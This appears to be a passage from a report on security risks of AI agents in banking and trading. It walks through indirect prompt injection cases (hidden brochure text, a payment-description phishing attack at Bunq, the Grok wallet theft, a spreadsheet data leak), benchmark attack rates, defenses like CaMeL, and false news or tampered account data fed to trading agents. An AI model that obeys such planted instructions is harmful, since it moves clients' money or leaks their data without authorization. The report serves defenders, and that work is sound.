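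US law does not yet settle whether banks must offer such a path. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share account data, free of charge, with companies their customers authorize. A federal court blocked enforcement, and the April 2026 compliance date for the largest banks passed without effect. The bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August. Open questions include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's authorized representative, both of which will affect agents.

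### Signed purchase instructions

A token shows that an agent may make a certain kind of payment, but not that the agent's owner wanted a particular one. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), released in 2025, adds digitally signed instructions called mandates. A digital signature is a code computed from a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key was used to sign the document and that nobody has altered the document since.

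*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent makes a purchase when the customer is present to approve it. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes. The agent chooses a $90 pair, and the merchant signs the details of the sale. The agent then selects a payment method from a credential provider, the company that holds the customer's payment details. The customer sees the purchase on a screen that no language model controls. Once the customer consents, the system signs one mandate showing the merchant that the customer approved the sale and another authorizing the payment.

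Both mandates contain the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from the merchant's signed sale. If someone attaches the payment mandate to a different sale, the hashes don't match and the payment fails. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The merchant checks that the sale is the one it signed, and its payment processor completes the transaction. The receipts and mandates remain as evidence in case of a dispute.

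A version released in April 2026 also lets the agent buy while the customer is away. The customer first signs "open" mandates with limits, such as size 9 running shoes for under $100. The mandates include the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching secret key can use them. When the agent finds suitable shoes, it signs the final mandates itself, and the merchant and credential provider check its key and the limits. Someone who stole the secret key could still make purchases, but only within the limits the customer signed.

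The card networks Visa and Mastercard have schemes that help a merchant or bank identify an agent, which a password login cannot do. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, an agent signs its requests to a merchant's website so the merchant can tell an approved shopping agent from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives registered agents substitute card numbers that work within permissions the cardholder has set.

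*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) tested whether AP2's signatures protect a customer when someone manipulates the agent before it signs. The researchers built a shopping system on the protocol's first version, using Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash model, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In one test, they played a dishonest merchant and hid instructions in a product description, which is called indirect prompt injection. The system ranked the merchant's product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the customer's requirements. Without the attack, it made no such error in ten trials. The signatures remained valid because nobody had altered anything after signing.

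The customer in this test still had to approve the purchase and could have noticed the wrong shoes. If an agent bought alone under an open mandate, the customer would not have that chance. The mandate's limits would still apply, so a mandate for "this model, size 9, under $100" would give a dishonest merchant much less room to cheat than one for "the best shoes under $100".

In a second test, Debi and colleagues posed as a malicious user and tried to get the system to reveal another customer's payment details. The system revealed them in two of ten trials and partly attempted to in three more. With so few trials, the true disclosure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. In one failure, the model accepted the attacker's claim to be someone else without checking it and retrieved that person's data. Ordinary software could prevent this by looking up only the logged-in customer's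 records.

Aviv and colleagues examined the April 2026 version more broadly. They cataloged 48 threats across five ways of arranging the system and rated eight as high risk in at least one arrangement. They demonstrated all eight, along with countermeasures, on a system they built themselves. They had found no complete public deployment to test, so the results show that the attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed against a working service. The April 2026 version added defenses against replay, in which an attacker reuses an old mandate, after earlier researchers had found that weakness.

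### Agents inside firms

Banks can identify their own agents more easily than their customers' agents, but only if they give each agent a separate identity. Firms often give software a service account, a login that belongs to no individual. Suppose 12 advisers at the hypothetical wealth manager each have an agent, and all 12 agents share one service account with the program that produces nightly client reports. If one agent is hijacked and downloads 300 client files, the access log records only the account's name. To stop the downloads, the firm may have to disable the account, which also stops the other 11 agents and the reports.

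If each agent uses its adviser's own login, the log shows that 300 files were opened under a particular adviser's account, but not whether the adviser or the agent opened them. An innocent adviser then has no way to prove that the agent was responsible, and the agent also becomes an easy excuse for a dishonest adviser.

Many programs identify themselves with a key, a long string of characters that works like a password and may never expire. Programmers copy these keys into settings files and test systems, where people forget about them. A leaked key may still work months later. If a firm instead uses tokens that expire after 15 minutes, a stolen token soon becomes useless. Short-lived tokens do not stop a hijacked agent, which can keep requesting new ones until the firm withdraws its permission.

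BNY's "digital employees" are an example of agents with separate identities. In June 2025 the bank had two types, neither with broad access to company information, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*. One found weaknesses in the bank's systems and repaired them with a human manager's approval, and the other validated payment instructions. An agent that repairs code doesn't need to open payment records, so an attempt under its own login would stand out.

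When an agent works for a particular employee, the firm needs a record of both identities. An extension to OAuth called token exchange supports this with a token that names the employee and the software acting for them. The wealth manager's log could then show that an adviser's agent, not the adviser, opened a client's file at 3:02 p.m. The firm should store that log where neither the adviser nor the agent can edit it.

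## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An attacker can hide instructions in any text an agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a company filing. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it skewed the shoe rankings in Debi and colleagues' test. A bank that gives each agent its own login can tell which agent opened a file, but not whose instructions the agent was following.

### One stream of text

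Before each step, the supporting program joins the developer's rules, the owner's request, the list of tools and all earlier tool results into one text. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. Any earlier token can affect that calculation, whoever wrote it.

The program uses special markers to show where the owner's message and a tool's output start, and developers train models to give the owner's message priority. These markers make it less likely that a stranger's email will determine the next tool call, but they cannot rule it out because they are tokens like the rest of the input. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, identifies this limitation as a key cause of the attacks.

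Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms that asked for a name, and the database ran them. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats a name as a command. This fix isn't available for a language model, because it receives instructions and data through the same input.

Financial work makes the separation harder because outside text often contains legitimate requests. A client may email "please sell 50 of my shares", and the adviser may want the agent to do it. An agent that ignored every request in an email could not handle client mail. The model therefore has to judge who is entitled to ask for what, and attackers write their text to mislead that judgment. Of the techniques Unit 42 found on live websites for getting past a model's safeguards, 85% were social engineering, such as posing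 as an administrator or presenting the request as a compliance task.

### From a brochure to a calendar entry

Suppose a tester at the hypothetical wealth manager wants to know whether an adviser's agent will follow a stranger's instructions. The tester adds an instruction to a fund brochure, in white type on a white background, for any AI that reads the document to put a lunch appointment in the calendar. The tester then emails the brochure to the adviser, who asks the agent to summarize it.

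The model's first tool call opens the attachment. Text extraction software usually discards colors, so the white sentence appears among the fund's fees and past returns with no sign that a person could not have seen it. The program labels the whole text as tool output, adds it to the model's input and runs the model again to choose the next step.

The model may write only the summary. If it first writes a call to the calendar tool, the program checks that the tool exists and that the call includes a date and a time. The program cannot check why the model made the call, because the call does not record which sentence prompted it. The appointment goes into the calendar, the model then writes the summary, and the adviser may notice nothing.

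If the agent had a payment tool instead of a calendar, an attacker could use the same steps to move money. The attacker doesn't always need to hide the text. Unit 42 found that 38% of the injections it detected were in plain view, often in parts of a page that few people read.

A bank's own records can carry the instructions too. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) described a test at Bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent an account €0.02 and put instructions in the transfer's description. When the account holder asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the description, and the instructions turned its reply into a personalized phishing message. The assistant did not move any money, but a customer has more reason to trust a message in the bank's own app than one in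 an email.

### A wallet theft and a spreadsheet leak

A successful injection can make an agent reveal private data or do something its owner did not authorize. There are documented cases of both from 2026.

The first involved Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, and Bankr, a service whose software agent makes cryptocurrency transactions in response to posts there. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. Grok's public posts could therefore work as payment orders. In May, an attacker used a digital membership token in Grok's wallet, which apparently let the wallet make a wider range of transfers. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code that led Grok to post a transfer instruction, which Bankr carried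 out.

BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the transfer at about $150,000, while OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr said that about 80% of the money was returned. The attack is a borderline case of indirect injection because the attacker addressed Grok openly instead of planting text in a document. But Bankr made the usual mistake of treating text that a stranger had shaped as an order from the wallet's owner.

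PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes an attack on a spreadsheet agent from Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and expense software. A user opened a workbook containing a confidential financial model and imported a dataset from outside. Instructions hidden in the dataset led the agent to insert a formula that sent figures from the model to an outside address. The agent could edit the sheet without the user's approval. The attack was a demonstration by security researchers, not a theft, and Ramp said it had fixed the flaw by March 16. PromptArmor also showed a nearly identical attack on Anthropic's Claude for Excel, and in May it reported a flaw in ChatGPT for Google Sheets to OpenAI.

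The two cases need different protections. Requiring a person to approve every transfer would probably have stopped the wallet theft, but it would not have applied to the spreadsheet, where the harmful step looked like an ordinary edit. Preventing formulas from contacting outside addresses would have stopped the spreadsheet leak but not the theft.

### Payment scams on the open web

In April 2026, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, described a web page with hidden instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. News coverage credited Forcepoint with the discovery, but Unit 42 had already published the same attack on March 3, as the seventh of twelve cases, and had found it on two websites.

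Sewani argues that the attack was meant for immediate use, because the page specified the amount, the payment link and each step. Neither report records a completed payment. A single $5,000 transfer is the kind of request that a spending limit or fraud check is most likely to stop.

A later scam involved a much smaller payment. In July, the security company Zscaler described two campaigns, one of which disguised a payment scam as software documentation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The attackers also manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find the pages. The scam page requested 0.0012 ether, worth a few dollars. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that attackers may deliberately request such small sums to stay within agents' spending limits. In an isolated test, Zscaler tried the page on 26 models with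 browsing and payment tools, and four paid. The attacker's real wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount on the page, so there is no sign that the scam worked on an agent outside the test.

These attacks seem to be spreading, though most are still crude. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google scanned an archive of public web pages and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. The most common aim in Unit 42's data, at 29%, was to make an AI produce irrelevant output. Google's scan left out social media, and no scan of public pages can find instructions in a private email to a bank, where a serious attacker would be more likely to put them.

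Some hidden instructions are advertising. In *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, Turrin reports finding instructions for AI readers to recommend a particular company in a report on tokenized bank deposits. Turrin gave the report to four assistants and asked for the leading source in the field. Three named the company, though one, Claude, also warned that the document contained hidden instructions. Turrin asked each assistant only one question, and the test doesn't show what they would have answered from a copy without the instructions. Still, an analyst who asked an agent to compare suppliers could receive paid promotion presented as research.

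### Measured success rates

The attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the attack achieves its goal. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) measured it under fairly realistic conditions. The researchers installed OpenClaw, an agent program that people can run on their own machines, on a rented server and gave it working test accounts for email and chat, a web browser and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Each of 169 test cases combined a channel, a way of presenting the attack and one of five goals, such as sending cryptocurrency to the attacker or emailing out a summary of the owner's inbox. An attack counted as a success only if the planted text influenced the agent and it achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged the results, and the researchers also checked evidence such as sent emails and transaction records.

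The table shows how many attacks succeeded against three of the five models.

| Channel (cases per model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Email (50) | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Documents on the agent's computer (50) | 0 | 17 | 15 |
| Links to shared code (4) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Tutorials posted online (50) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All (169) | 18 (10.7%) | 46 (27.2%) | 50 (29.6%) |

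Every group-chat attack succeeded on every model. Zhao and colleagues traced this partly to OpenClaw, which gave messages from anyone in the group the same label as the owner's requests. A developer could correct the labeling, but using a better model did not help. Without the group-chat cases, the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 falls to 3 in 154, about 2%, while the rate for GPT-5.3-Codex falls only to 20%. A firm choosing a model for an agent that reads client email would learn more from the email row than from the totals.

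Other tests found quite different rates. *INFUSE* (2026) covered 19 models and found an average rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the outcomes, but 15.4% when fixed checks did. The highest rate for a single model was 41.9%, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks on agents handling legal correspondence and court filings succeeded 58.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 56.3% against Gemini 3 Pro, but only 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6 running on Anthropic's own agent software. One of the most effective attacks, which changed the recipient of a confidential email, worked in up to 88% of cases against GPT-5.2. A bank that lets an agent send client statements faces much the same risk.

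A low attack success rate can also mean that a model is too weak to carry out the attack. In *AgentDojo* (2024), an early benchmark, attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 1% of the time against Command-R+. But Command-R+ completed only a quarter of its ordinary tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. An assessor should therefore ask for both the attack success rate and the task completion rate.

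Most benchmarks use a fixed list of attacks written in advance, but a determined attacker tries a wording, observes the result and revises it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses this way in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the defenses had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers could query the defended systems repeatedly, which a stranger who emails a bank usually cannot do. Their success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a bank's agent will fail, but it shows that a defense's score against old attacks is weak evidence that it will stop new ones.

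### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the 10.7% rate for Claude Opus 4.6, ten attempts would have about a 68% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.893^10). PYMNTS's *The Web Is Gaslighting AI Agents and Nobody Can Tell* reports that Anthropic has described even a 1% rate as a significant risk for a large company. At that rate, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

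Real attempts are not independent, partly because success depends on the channel. The 10.7% figure averages a channel that always worked with two that never did. An attacker in the agent's group chat would need only one message. For an attacker who could only send email, the success rate would be 2%, and at least one of ten emails would succeed about 18% of the time. Even these email figures are uncertain because they rest on one success in 50 attempts, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%.

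In November 2025, Anthropic measured how repeated attempts affect the success of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, using a private benchmark of strong attacks called Agent Red Teaming (ART). A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63.0% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The gap at 100 attempts suggests that some targets are easy to attack while others resist nearly every attempt. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from 12.5% with one attempt to 92.0% with 100. Zhao and colleagues note that Anthropic used ART again, along with adaptive attacks, in the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for its newer Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models.

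*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a public competition. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded in 0.5% of them, yet they achieved 13 of the 37 harmful goals at least once. If they had spread their attempts evenly across the goals and every attempt had had the same chance of success, they should have achieved about 30, so the successes were evidently concentrated on the easier goals. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 8.5% of attempts succeeded, participants achieved all 37.

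An attacker who sees a refusal can change the wording, so the tenth attempt may be better than the first. Attackers can also rehearse in private by renting the same model, building a similar agent and testing hundreds of versions before sending the bank the one that works. The bank would then see a single email and no failed attempts. If an attacker has to experiment on the live system, the bank has a chance to notice and block the sender, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed.

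### Training and filters lower the odds

Developers can train a model to resist hidden instructions by showing it many documents whose instructions conflict with the owner's request and rewarding it for keeping to the request. This training probably explains some of the difference between models in the same test. But it only makes the model less likely to follow such instructions, and it gives no assurance about wording that nobody has tried yet. Google's security team similarly writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) that this is not a problem that can be solved once and then left.

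An agent that resists hijacking can still become less useful under attack. In *INFUSE*, attackers hijacked Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of cases, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the material it read contained attacks. The model may have become too cautious, or the planted text may have distracted it. Either way, an attacker who only wanted to disrupt a bank's agent would have partly succeeded.

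Filters scan incoming text before the model reads it. The simplest ones look for known phrases, and others use a second model trained to recognize attacks. Phrase matching also flags harmless text, such as security articles that quote attackers' phrases. Google found so many such pages in its web scan that false alarms became a major obstacle. Suppose the wealth manager's agents read 5,000 emails and documents a day, of which two contain attacks. A filter that catches both but wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 52 alerts, 50 of them false. Staff who dismiss that many false alarms every day may well dismiss a real attack.

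A related technique, spotlighting, marks outside text to help the model recognize it, for example by inserting a special character between the words. It requires few resources, and in its developers' tests in 2024 it cut attack success rates from more than 50% to below 2%. The 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked included spotlighting, several filters and specially trained models. These measures are still worth having because they stop careless attackers and make careful ones work harder, but they don't justify letting an agent move large sums.

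### Designs that keep outside text from choosing actions

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow planted instructions and to build the system so that those instructions do less harm. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one that can call tools and one that reads untrusted text.

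The customer at the start of this report has an agent that sells half the position in any company that cuts its profit forecast. In a system like CaMeL, a planning model reads only the customer's instruction and writes a short program to carry it out. The program lists the holdings, fetches the news on each company, uses a second model to check the articles for a forecast cut, and sells half the shares if the answer is yes. The second model has no tools, and the program accepts only "yes" or "no" from it.

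Ordinary software then runs the program line by line and records where each value came from. Before it places an order, it applies rules the developer wrote, such as requiring that the stock's name and the number of shares come from the account records and never from an article. Hidden instructions in an article to buy an obscure stock would have no effect, because the program contains no step that buys anything and the second model cannot add one.

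This protection does not depend on either model recognizing the attack. However persuasive the text is, it cannot add a step to the program or send data where the rules forbid. This guarantee holds only if the software has no bugs and the rules cover the right cases. Debenedetti and colleagues also acknowledge that some information can leak indirectly, for example if the number of web requests the program makes depends on a private figure.

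CaMeL's drawbacks are moderate for well-defined work. On AgentDojo, it completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defense. It also used nearly three times as much text per task, which makes it more expensive to run. Someone has to write and maintain rules for each tool, and customers who must confirm too many exceptions may start approving them without looking. CaMeL is poorly suited to open-ended tasks. If an adviser tells an agent to "read my email and deal with whatever is urgent", the planning model cannot write the steps in advance, because they depend on the content of the emails.

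Researchers have since tried to recover some of that flexibility. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, lets the model plan one step at a time but labels data by whether it is trustworthy and who may see it. Once untrusted data has influenced the plan, the software blocks sensitive actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) extended CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes out every possible branch before the agent looks at anything. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, a much larger loss than CaMeL's. An attacker could still use a misleading screen to push the agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

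A firm can add simpler protection to an existing agent by checking each tool call against fixed rules before it runs. Zhao and colleagues combined such rules with a phrase filter and repeated their tests on GPT-5.3-Codex. The attacks' success rate fell from 27.2% to zero. In a separate run of ordinary tasks, the rules sent only eight of 899 tool calls to a person for approval and blocked one. But the researchers had written seven of the rules for the sensitive resources in their own test, and they did not adapt the attacks to the defense. Fixed rules reliably stop the calls they describe, such as a transfer to an unapproved account, but not harmful calls that nobody thought to describe, so a firm still needs caps on what the agent can order.

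Even CaMeL cannot tell whether an article is true. In the customer's case, hidden instructions could still make the second model answer "yes" when the company had not cut its forecast, and the agent would then sell 100 shares. An attacker could also get a "yes" by publishing a false story with no hidden instructions.

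## False news and corrupted account records

An agent can lose money while doing exactly what its owner asked. If a customer tells an agent to sell half the position in any company that cuts its profit forecast, anyone who can publish a convincing false story about a cut may be able to make the agent sell. Someone who can alter the agent's record of the account's holdings can do similar damage, because the agent will then make decisions that suit the false record rather than the actual portfolio.

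### A lie with no instructions in it

Suppose two texts reach the customer's agent. The first instructs any AI that reads it to sell its shares in the manufacturer. The second falsely reports that federal investigators arrested the manufacturer's chief executive overnight. A filter might catch the first, because news stories rarely contain instructions addressed to a machine. The second contains no instructions, and a true report of an arrest would use the same words, so a filter that looks only at the text cannot tell that the report is false.

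*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compared the two kinds of attack on a simple trading agent. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older, inexpensive model, with prices and news for 15 US stocks. Injected instructions changed its decision in 14% of runs, and false or misleading information in 62%. A quarter of the instruction attacks tried to misuse tools that this agent did not have, and without them the rate for injected instructions is 16%. The size of the gap may differ for other models, but its direction makes sense because the agent has a reason to reject an order to abandon its strategy, whereas it needs news to carry the strategy out.

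An attacker profits by taking a position before the story appears, for example by selling a stock short and then publishing false bad news about the company. The attacker never accesses a victim's account, and each victim's records show an ordinary sale with a plausible reason. The attacker needs to deceive an agent that manages a lot of money, or many agents that read the same story, because a single small account would hardly be worth the effort. Wang and Saxena estimated that an agent with $20,000 to spend would lose only $5 to $20 through its own effect on the price of a thinly traded stock.

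False news can make money for its victims, so an owner who watches only for losses could miss the attack. In a two-month simulation on real prices, repeated false good news left $10,000 accounts an average of $1,309 better off than they would otherwise have been, mostly because of a large gain on one of the six stocks. Repeated false bad news cost them $309.

### A fake investigation

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as part of a framework they call FARSIGHT. In each call, the model received a description of an account with 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon Mobil and was asked for one order to buy, sell or hold. The researchers varied the price change over the previous five minutes, from −6% to +6%, and whether the account had just bought the shares or was already down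 3% on them. Half of the descriptions included a single unsourced report that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company's accounting. Each model received all 108 descriptions three times, for 324 calls per model.

Luna sold in 77% of the cases with the fake report, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in 100%. Nearly every sale covered the whole holding. Without the report, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek and Gemini still reacted to prices, but less consistently. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and the account was already down. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had only recently opened the position.

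Other bad news had a similar effect. When the researchers replaced the investigation with a forecast cut or a chief executive's resignation, DeepSeek sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20. This was also true with a longer prompt in which analysts summarized the situation and a risk manager urged the trader to protect its capital. Without a headline, the longer prompt led to only four or five sales in 27 cases.

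If the report of an accounting investigation were true, selling might well be the right decision. The mistake is to treat one unsourced sentence as established fact. But the test required an immediate order, so the models had no opportunity to look for a second report. An agent with a search tool might do better if its instructions or software made it check for one.

### Four old hoaxes

False reports moved markets long before language models could trade. In August 2000, a fake press release about Emulex, a US maker of data-storage networking equipment, cut the company's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. The release's author had sold the shares short. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press account on Twitter and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. In 2022, an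 impostor with a verified Twitter account announced that the drug maker Eli Lilly was giving insulin away. In 2023, a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon spread online.

Wang and Saxena replayed all four to the same three models, naming the source under which each had first appeared. The table shows how often each model sold.

| Hoax | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
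|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, 2013, without Obama's name | Under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| Pentagon report, 2023 | Under 4% | 99% | 90% |

For the AP tweet, the researchers had changed "Barack Obama" to "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases. In 98 of the 116 replies where it didn't sell, it mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. It had apparently recognized a famous story from its training data, and changing one name was enough to prevent this. A bank that tests its agent on well-known hoaxes could therefore get a reassuring result without learning much about how the agent would handle a new one.

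Luna's caution looks more useful, because when it refused to trade on the AP and Pentagon reports, it nearly always wrote that the news needed confirmation. Yet it sold every time on the Emulex release, possibly because dozens of outlets would quickly report an explosion in Washington, while a company's announcement normally comes from one source. If so, Luna is least cautious about the kind of news that is easiest to fake about a small company.

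### What makes a false report effective

Small signs of credibility in a news report can affect an agent's decision more than the claim itself. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a report of a chief executive's arrest changed the agent's decision every time, but never did so without either the mention of federal investigators or the urgent wording. Each version ran only five times on one stock, so the exact figures are weak evidence. Still, an attacker can easily add a named authority and the word "BREAKING", and a filter that penalized them would also penalize real breaking news.

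Wang and Saxena added up to 240 general market headlines alongside the false report in the feed for three stocks, and the attack still worked every time. None of those headlines contradicted the false report, so the test does not show what would happen if the company issued a denial.

Test results can depend on how the tester presents the false report. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored all the planted reports when the tester labeled them as adversarial. When the same reports appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed, they changed its decision 46% of the time. An assessor who sees a 0% attack success rate should check whether the attack was labeled in the test.

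A false article can affect an agent only if the agent finds it. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) studies this with systems that search the news and then forecast stock returns and other events. Zhang and Stadie wrote one fabricated article for each question. When they placed it directly in the model's input, it reversed 82% of the stock forecasts that had pointed the other way. Running the system again without the article reversed 17%.

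The researchers then added the false article to an archive of several thousand news passages and let each system search for itself. A system that searched once found the article in 17% of runs. Reconstructions of two leading commercial systems found it in about 90%, because they run many searches. The article reversed fewer of their forecasts once found, since it was only one of many passages they read.

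The attack had little effect on the system's average accuracy. When the false article happened to point in the right direction, the share of correct forecasts rose from 46% to 86%, and when it pointed in the wrong direction, the share fell from 50% to 15%. A customer who checked the system's overall record would see little wrong, even though the attacker now largely determined which way the system bet.

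### Edited headlines and teams of agents

An attacker may be able to alter a genuine headline in ways that mislead trading software but that a person wouldn't notice. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, tested two such edits. The first replaces letters in a company's name with identical-looking ones from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "А" for a Latin "A", so the software fails to match the headline to the stock. The second adds a clause about heavy losses and uses web code to hide it from readers, though a program that collects the page still picks it up. The system tested was closer to a conventional algorithm than to an agent. It combined a price forecast with a language model's score of how good or bad each headline was.

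The swapped letters misled FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, 99% of the time, and the hidden clause misled it 67% of the time. Edits on one day of a 14-month simulation reduced annual returns by up to 17.7 percentage points. On average, they reduced cumulative returns by about 3.5%. The system still made a profit, so its owners might not have suspected tampering.

Adding lookalike letters or hidden text to a published news story requires a rogue editor or access to the publisher's systems, so it is harder than posting a false story. It is also easier to stop, because software can convert lookalike letters to standard ones and discard text that a reader would not see. These steps do not protect against false claims in visible text.

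Some trading systems divide the work among several agents, in the hope that one will catch another's mistake. According to Wang and Saxena, Na and colleagues tested four such designs with attacks tailored to each agent's role and concluded that none was inherently robust. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* takes a similar approach, with separate attacks on an analyst, a researcher, a trader and a risk manager.

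Wang and Saxena's results suggest that the way agents are arranged greatly affects how easily false news misleads them. In their test on eight stocks, false information changed a single agent's decision 75% of the time. When three analysts debated before a trader acted, the rate was still 74%, because the analysts repeated the story to one another until it looked like a consensus. When the analysts instead reported separately to an agent that combined their views, the rate fell to 9%. The study did not test how these teams respond to true reports of the same kind, so the last design may simply be slow to act on any dramatic news. All three analysts also read the same feed, so their agreement would not count as independent confirmation.

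### Attacking one component at a time

False news is only one way to mislead a trading agent. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) attacked five parts of the trading process separately. They gave each agent $5,000 and let it trade about 100 large US stocks in a replay of the market from October 1 to October 31. They tested "adaptive" agents, which chose their own tools and steps, and "procedural" agents, which always went through the same stages of analysis, decision and execution.

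The table gives each agent's return over the month, followed by its maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall in the account's value from a peak to a later low.

| Attack | Adaptive, clean | Adaptive, attacked | Procedural, clean | Procedural, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news | 11.6%, fall of 4.7% | 5.3%, fall of 4.9% | No comparable run | 5.8%, fall of 1.0% |
| Altered prompts | 7.8%, fall of 2.3% | 0.9%, fall of 8.1% | 0.9%, fall of 1.6% | 0.6%, fall of 1.8% |
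| Poisoned memory | 7.8%, fall of 2.3% | 1.9%, fall of 3.4% | 1.0%, fall of 1.5% | −0.2%, fall of 1.7% |
| Tampered account state | 7.8%, fall of 2.3% | 9.8%, fall of 3.1% | 0.9%, fall of 1.6% | −61.0%, fall of 92.0% |

The false-news attack replaced genuine stories with invented crises and breakthroughs but left prices unchanged. The adaptive agent's return fell by more than half compared with its run on genuine news. The procedural agent returned 5.8% under the attack, and Yan and colleagues conclude that its fixed stages partly protected it. That return is hard to interpret, however, because the agent had no clean run that included news, and its clean runs in the other tests returned only about 1%.

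The researchers reversed the prompts' cues about when to buy and sell. The adaptive agent went from 47 trades to 391 and at one point had almost all its money in one stock. The procedural agent kept trading at about its usual rate but chose worse trades.

To falsify tool data, Yan and colleagues replaced the agent's source of prices and social media posts with a hostile MCP server that behaved normally until a set date. It then quoted Microsoft at $200 a share, about 61% below the real price, and Apple at $100. The agent bought both. The next day the server quoted prices near the real ones, and the agent sold everything to lock in gains that did not exist. On the third day it wrongly treated the Apple shares as still in its account. The data it received that day also suggested that it had kept some of its holdings, which may partly explain the error. Yan and colleagues describe these decisions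 but give no return to compare with the others. In a real account, an order to buy five Microsoft shares at the market price would have cost about $2,600 instead of the $1,000 implied by the false quote.

The memory attack added invented trades, with real prices and times, to the file where the agent kept its positions. The agent mistook these trades for its own and planned around them. Its returns declined gradually, with no sudden loss that might have alerted anyone.

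The most destructive attack left the real account record correct and changed only what the agent saw when it checked its holdings. The procedural agent kept selling because it still saw shares that it had already sold. The account allowed short selling, so the agent built up a huge short position in a rising market and finished with about $1,900 of its $5,000. A ban on short selling would have stopped the sales once the agent had sold its real shares.

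The same method raised the adaptive agent's return from 7.8% to 9.8%. The agent always saw a holding of zero in one stock, so it kept buying more, and the stock happened to rise. The buying also increased its risk, because as much as 63% of the portfolio was in that stock, and a fall in its price would have reversed the result.

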